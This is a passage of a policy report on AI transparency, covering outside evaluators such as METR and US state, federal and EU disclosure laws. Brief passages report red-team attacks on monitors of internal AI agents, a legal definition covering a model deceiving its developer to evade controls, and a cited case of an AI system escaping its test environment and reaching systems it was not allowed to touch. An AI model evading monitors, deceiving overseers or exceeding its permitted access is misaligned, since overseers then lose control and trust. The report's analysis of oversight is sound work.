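Outside evaluators need access to the right version of a model. If they test the public version, they may miss a stronger one that the company already uses internally, and if they test a prerelease version, they may be evaluating a model that customers never get. Ordinary researchers often have trouble getting even basic access. Five of the thirteen companies in the FMTI disclosed that they give outside researchers credits to use their models: Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta and Writer. Only Amazon and IBM disclosed whether they offer special access to selected groups and how many users have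 it.

Time is another limit. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic amounted to about 27 weeks of work for one person. That is a lot for an outside review, but not much for understanding how a large company develops its models. Shorter visits can still be useful if the question is narrow. In separate exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI, testers spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor the companies' internal AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities at Anthropic and a number at OpenAI, according to METR's list of its work.

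Evaluators also have to be free to publish unfavorable results. Epoch AI could publish a low score for o3 even though OpenAI owned the questions. However, it had earlier needed OpenAI's permission to disclose who had paid for them. For researchers without a contract, a company's terms of use may forbid the attacks they want to test. The FMTI therefore asks each developer whether it would take legal action against people who test its model in good faith.

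A testing firm that depends on developers for its income has a reason not to annoy them, even if its contract guarantees freedom to publish. Five companies in the FMTI (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) named the outside parties they hire to evaluate risks, which at least lets readers look for conflicts of interest. METR avoids payment from the companies it reviews and raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. It still relies on those companies for access and free use of models, and a company unhappy with one review could refuse the next. An organisation founded to study the dangers of AI may also lean towards finding them, so independence from developers doesn't guarantee a neutral result.

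Finally, evaluators need good security. METR disclosed two incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models in one and probed METR's public systems in the other. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but the incidents give developers a fair reason to limit what an evaluator may take away, especially if it holds details of unreleased models from several competitors.

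### Is access enough?

Companies agreed to more outside scrutiny in 2026 than the FMTI had recorded a year earlier. Four joined METR's pilot study, and METR evaluated at least two major models before release, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic also accepted terms that let METR reveal where evidence had been redacted. These agreements covered particular reviews, so a company that took part this year can decline next year unless a law requires it to participate.

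Access alone proves little, because the company decides what data to collect and an evaluator may not know what to ask for. METR's review of the February report shows that internal evidence can be weak, and the November assessment shows that even specialists with strong access can be unsure what the evidence means. A company can also gain credibility from inviting an evaluator, even if few people read the evaluator's report.

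METR's record is some evidence that access has not made it uncritical. It criticised Anthropic's reasoning in May, and after Anthropic gave it access again, it criticised the company's wording in November. But this record doesn't show whether METR interpreted the redacted evidence correctly. Brinsa reports that most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment judged that progress had about doubled.

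Independent evaluators need checking too. The most direct way would be to give a second group the same private evidence and have it make its own estimate before seeing METR's. If the two estimates agreed, readers would have a reason to trust the result without seeing the data. If one group estimated 1.3 and the other 3, readers would learn that the evidence is too ambiguous to support a single number.

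## What does the law require AI developers to disclose?

No US federal law written for AI requires developers to publish what data they used to train a model, how much computing they used or how they tested the result. More general rules, such as those for companies that sell shares, do lead to some disclosure.

Some state and European laws require disclosures that US federal law does not. California has required large developers to publish information about catastrophic risks since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027. The European Union has required a public summary of training data for new models since August 2025. None of these laws requires a developer to publish its training compute or usage figures, two of the subjects Wan and colleagues found companies were most secretive about.

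### US federal law

For a while, the federal government imposed one AI-specific reporting duty on developers. An October 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to make companies tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations, including the results of safety tests. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Because the reports had gone to officials rather than the public, the change mainly reduced what the government could learn.

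Nothing had replaced that duty when the AI Index came out in April 2026. A December 2025 executive order directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models. In July 2026, members of Congress were still promising to pass a law creating such a standard, which suggests that the commission had not adopted one.

Federal testing of models is voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under agreements with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first of these agreements in 2024. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), an executive order has also set up voluntary federal reviews of frontier models. Officials who review a model do not necessarily publish what they find.

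Procurement rules are binding, but the information they require goes mainly to the buyer. Under a December 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, agencies that buy language models must ask the vendor for an acceptable-use policy and a model, system or data card. Most developers already publish such documents, so the rule gives everyone else little new information.

Securities law requires much more disclosure, though more about the company than about its models. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the information investors need. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filing of 2 November disclosed quarterly revenue of $17 billion and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. In its amended S-1 of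 10 November, Anthropic also stated that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

These filings are a recent exception to the claim about federal law, but they show how much Anthropic has promised to spend on computing in total, not how much computing it used to train a particular model. A private company that isn't offering shares to the public doesn't have to make such filings. Consumer law helps even less, because it forbids deceptive claims but doesn't generally require developers to make any.

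### Who California's SB 53 covers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom argued when he signed it that states had a role while there was no comprehensive federal framework.

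AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full text of the law, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

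SB 53's computing threshold is high enough to exclude some well-known models. Meta reported 7.38 million hours on H100 chips for Llama 4. At 10^15 operations per second, a generous rate for that chip in training, this is about 2.7 × 10^25 operations, roughly a quarter of the threshold. By the same calculation, IBM's 832,102 chip-hours for Granite 3.0 8B come to about 3% of the threshold. Llama 4 alone would not have brought Meta under SB 53, though the company may have trained a larger model.

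The public loses little information when the law excludes IBM, because IBM already discloses more than the law requires. Excluding Llama 4 matters more, since Meta's FMTI score fell by 29 points between the last two editions. Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions.

### What developers must publish in California

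Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially changes an old one. For a developer below the revenue threshold, the report needs only seven items:

- the company's website
- a way to contact the company
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
- the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions on use

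Most customers could find nearly all of this on a product page. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results of those assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains the required information is enough.

A large developer must also publish a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it deals with ten subjects. These include the thresholds it uses to recognise dangerous capabilities, its security for unreleased model weights and the risks from its internal use of models. The developer must review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days.

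SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, although the company still decides what to promise. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. That exception is broad. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2", for example, would be hard to treat as a violation, because it may well have been true.

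SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, or loss of control of the model. The law therefore doesn't require developers to report publicly on bias, privacy or everyday errors, however many people they affect.

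Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe each redaction and the reason for it as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This resembles METR's arrangement with Anthropic, which at least let readers see where information was missing.

### What only officials receive

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule, and they are exempt from public-records requests.

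A company doesn't have to publish a report on a model until it makes the model available to others, so it can use a stronger model internally for months without publishing a report on it. Such models changed METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing. Under SB 53, officials may learn about risks from these models that are not disclosed to the public.

Incident reports also go to the state and are exempt from public-records requests. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 2027, the office will send the legislature and governor a yearly report with anonymised totals.

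Few events are likely to qualify as critical safety incidents. Unless another part of the definition applies, theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Deception can qualify without injury, but only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

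The final provisions of *SB 53* (GovBuddy, 2025) set a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Anthropic, with revenue of $17 billion a quarter, takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The penalty applies only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer must publish its seven items and report incidents, but SB 53 sets no civil penalty if it doesn't.

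### New York's RAISE Act

Amendments have made New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act very similar to SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to change it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it was not in force when the AI Index came out and still isn't in early December 2026.

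The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's thresholds and almost the same lists of what developers must publish. The main differences are in enforcement and in what goes to officials:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Description in the safety framework | How the company "approaches" each subject | "In detail", how it "handles" each subject |
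| Schedule for summaries of internal risks | Quarterly, or another reasonable schedule the company sets | Quarterly, or another schedule the regulator agrees to |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that one occurred |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
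| Information about ownership | None | Statement filed with the regulator |

The regulator is a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department has broad power to write rules under the act, which no California agency has under SB 53. The office could use that power to specify how much detail the phrase "in detail" requires. The act sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation, though the law firm describes fines as starting at that amount. As in California, these fines apply only to large developers.

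Neither law requires an independent check of what developers publish. California State Assembly's *SB 53*, an official analysis, reports that legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 while narrowing the California bill, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's final version also omits third-party audits, as well as whistleblower protections. California kept its whistleblower protections, so employees who work on critical safety risks can report a violation or a serious danger to the attorney general without retaliation. For now, these reports are the most likely way for the state to learn that a published summary is wrong.

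### Training data in California

Since January 2026, a different California law has required developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post documentation about their training data, according to the legislative digest reproduced by GovBuddy. The requirement covers systems released since the start of 2022, regardless of the developer's revenue or how much computing it uses.

This law, AB 2013, requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets, including their sources or owners and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. It therefore covers the subject on which companies score lowest in the FMTI, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act does. But a company might describe its sources only as public web pages and licensed collections, so the law's value depends on how much detail California demands.

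### Federal attempts to override state laws

The December 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considered the California and New York laws possible prime targets. An executive order does not by itself repeal a state law, so developers still have to comply with California's SB 53 unless Congress overrides it or a court blocks it.

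Congress has considered several ways to override state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden them for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that its wording could displace several state laws, including three on frontier developers.

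The two representatives then narrowed the override. Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would prevent states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers over catastrophic risk from frontier AI, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). According to the same document, states would keep their authority over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and procurement. This answered the main concern of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that now supports the bill.

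The narrower override would still target catastrophic risk, the subject of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The word "new" might save existing duties, but that reading would be hard to reconcile with the sponsors' promise of a single national standard. AB 2013 looks safer because it regulates disclosure about data, not catastrophic risk. If Congress does override SB 53, the statute's own terms require it to give way to federal law.

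### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act covers more models than the two state laws and requires more information, but most of it stays private. Its rules for "general-purpose AI models" (roughly, foundation models) have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Article 53 requires developers to provide information to three audiences.

A developer must publish a summary of its training content, following a template from the European Commission. The summary must list the largest sources, including the top 10% of the web domains from which the developer collected content. The developer reports the amount of text only as one of three ranges, the highest being anything over 10 trillion tokens. Leading models are trained on tens of trillions of tokens, so they would all fall into the highest range.

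Developers must give businesses that build products on the model documentation of its abilities and limits. Regulators can ask for a fuller file, which includes the number of parameters, the computing used, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI keep these facts from the public. Developers of open-source models are exempt from both kinds of documentation, unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

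The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. On the estimate given earlier, Llama 4 would be above this threshold but below California's. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $68 billion (four times Anthropic's latest quarterly revenue), the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, around 2,000 times California's maximum for one violation. The AI Office could well impose much less.

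Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the European law. All the models the FMTI team scored in 2025 are in this group, so the scores don't show whether the law works.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It also added a ban on apps that create fake nude images. Neither change affects what developers of general-purpose models must disclose.

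### The Code of Practice

Developers can show they comply with the EU rules by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the legal duties also apply to companies that don't sign. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency chapter includes a form for documenting a model, and the completed form goes mostly to regulators and business customers.

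Signatories scored 11.2 points higher than other companies in the 2025 FMTI. Counting Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI, Writer and xAI as signatories reproduces that gap, since the eight average 45.0 points and the other five average 33.8. But xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and the gap grows to 18.9 points if it counts as a non-signatory. Keeping xAI among the signatories and excluding IBM shrinks the gap to 4.1 points.

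The difference depends so much on two companies that it is poor evidence for any effect of the code. The timing is also wrong, since companies that filed FMTI reports had to do so by about mid-June, before the final code existed, though drafts had circulated for months. Wan and colleagues describe signatories as only slightly more transparent, trace most of the difference to downstream subjects such as usage policies, and don't attribute it to the code. A company with a large legal department may simply be more likely both to sign a code and to publish detailed terms of use.

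### Which gaps the laws reach

The table compares the main FMTI topics with what the laws require. The percentages are the average share of points companies earned in 2025.

| FMTI topic | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU, for the public | EU, for regulators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data properties (15%) and acquisition (31%) | Nothing | Summary of training content | More detail on how the developer obtained and selected data |
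| Compute (26%) | Nothing | Nothing | Computing, training time and energy |
| Model mitigations (37%) | Frameworks and summaries from large developers, on catastrophic risk | Nothing | Tests and safeguards, for models with systemic risk |
| Usage data (25%) | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing specific |
| Impact (29%) | Critical incidents, to officials | Nothing | Serious incidents, for models with systemic risk |
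| Usage policy (69%) | Intended uses and general restrictions | Nothing | Acceptable-use policy |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require the disclosures measured by any of the 29 FMTI indicators on data acquisition, data processing, data properties and compute. At most, publishing a report on a "frontier model" gives a very rough indication of compute, because it implies that the developer used more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic and OpenAI already earned most of their points on risk, so these laws largely require them to continue what they were doing. The laws could change more at xAI, which earned no points for risks or mitigations.

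The laws also do little to make benchmark scores comparable. A Californian risk summary need not include the prompts, computing power or number of attempts used to produce a result, and no law in the table requires developers to publish scores on a common set of tests. The file that European law requires for models with systemic risk includes evaluation results, but outside researchers have no right to see it.

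Usage figures are the clearest gap. Neither Californian nor European law requires developers to regularly publish statistics on how many people use a model or what they use it for. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve transparency on many of the most opaque subjects, so developers will probably not start publishing these figures without a new legal requirement.

### Proposals for a federal duty

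The FRONTIER Act is the most developed federal proposal. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) lists requirements for model cards, risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, which vary with the developer's size. Audits would be the biggest addition to what state law requires. The bill would also let a federal official restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day for breaking such an order.

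The bill's scope is closer to that of SB 53 than to that of the FMTI. The definition of catastrophic risk in Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) closely follows California's definition, including its exceptions. The sponsors' announcement does not mention training data, energy or usage. Assessment reports sent to the government would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026), so the public would depend on the model cards.

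Another House bill, H.R. 8094, is more flexible. Under the text on GovInfo, a federal commission would decide what information developers must publish, and could accept a system card as compliance. The commission could in principle require disclosures about data or energy without a new statute, but it could also require very little. Wan and colleagues report that a similar earlier bill, the Foundation Model Transparency Act, drew on the first edition of the FMTI.

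*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws.

None of these proposals was close to becoming law in September. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

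### Arguments for and against

The best argument for a federal disclosure duty is that it would bind competitors at the same time, which would weaken their main reason for secrecy. California's legislature gave a simpler reason when it passed SB 53. It found that some developers' voluntary reporting was not "consistent and sufficient", and the large differences in FMTI scores support that finding.

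Supporters also want faster and wider reporting of incidents. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, cited an AI system that had just escaped its developer's testing environment and reached systems it was not supposed to touch, and argued that such incidents should not stay "behind closed doors". California's SB 53 might not require a report of the incident as she described it, because nobody was hurt and it is unclear whether the system deceived its developer. Her example therefore supports a broad definition of incidents more than it supports copying SB 53 into federal law.

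Cost is a weak objection to the laws as written. If compliance cost a hypothetical $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and less than 0.01% for Anthropic. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, defended the FRONTIER Act on similar grounds, noting that it leaves out startups by tying coverage to research and development spending. A requirement for every developer would be harder to defend, and audits cost more than publishing existing documents.

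The objection about trade secrets is stronger, but it applies least to current US laws, because a summary of risk tests can omit the details of training. A law that filled the gaps the FMTI found in disclosure about data and compute would have to require information that companies say they keep from competitors. The EU has companies show most of this information only to regulators, which protects the secrets but doesn't help researchers, customers or rights holders. Publishing rounded totals for compute and energy would be a reasonable compromise, because outsiders already estimate them.

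Industry critics of the June draft objected mainly to audits and data-sharing. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about its "aggressive auditing regime". Other critics wanted the bill to go further. Americans for Responsible Innovation titled its 2026 piece *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. Nat Purser of AVERI, quoted by Capitol Releases, called the revised bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far but wanted improvements.

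In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed rules that go well beyond disclosure. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the leading labs and government power to block risky training. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", the charge that large companies want rules that smaller rivals can't afford or that officials will apply in the large companies' favour.

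Regulatory capture is a serious concern when a company needs permission to train or release a model, because an established developer could influence who gets it. The concern is weaker for a disclosure law that exempts small firms and requires the largest ones to reveal more. Large developers could still benefit by supporting a weak federal standard that overrides stronger state laws. The best protection would be a federal minimum that lets states require more, but that would sacrifice the uniformity the FRONTIER Act's sponsors want.

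Trump has made conflicting statements about AI regulation. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). A disclosure law might count as a guardrail rather than robust regulation, particularly if it replaced state laws. But the administration has shown more interest in limiting the states' rules than in writing its own.
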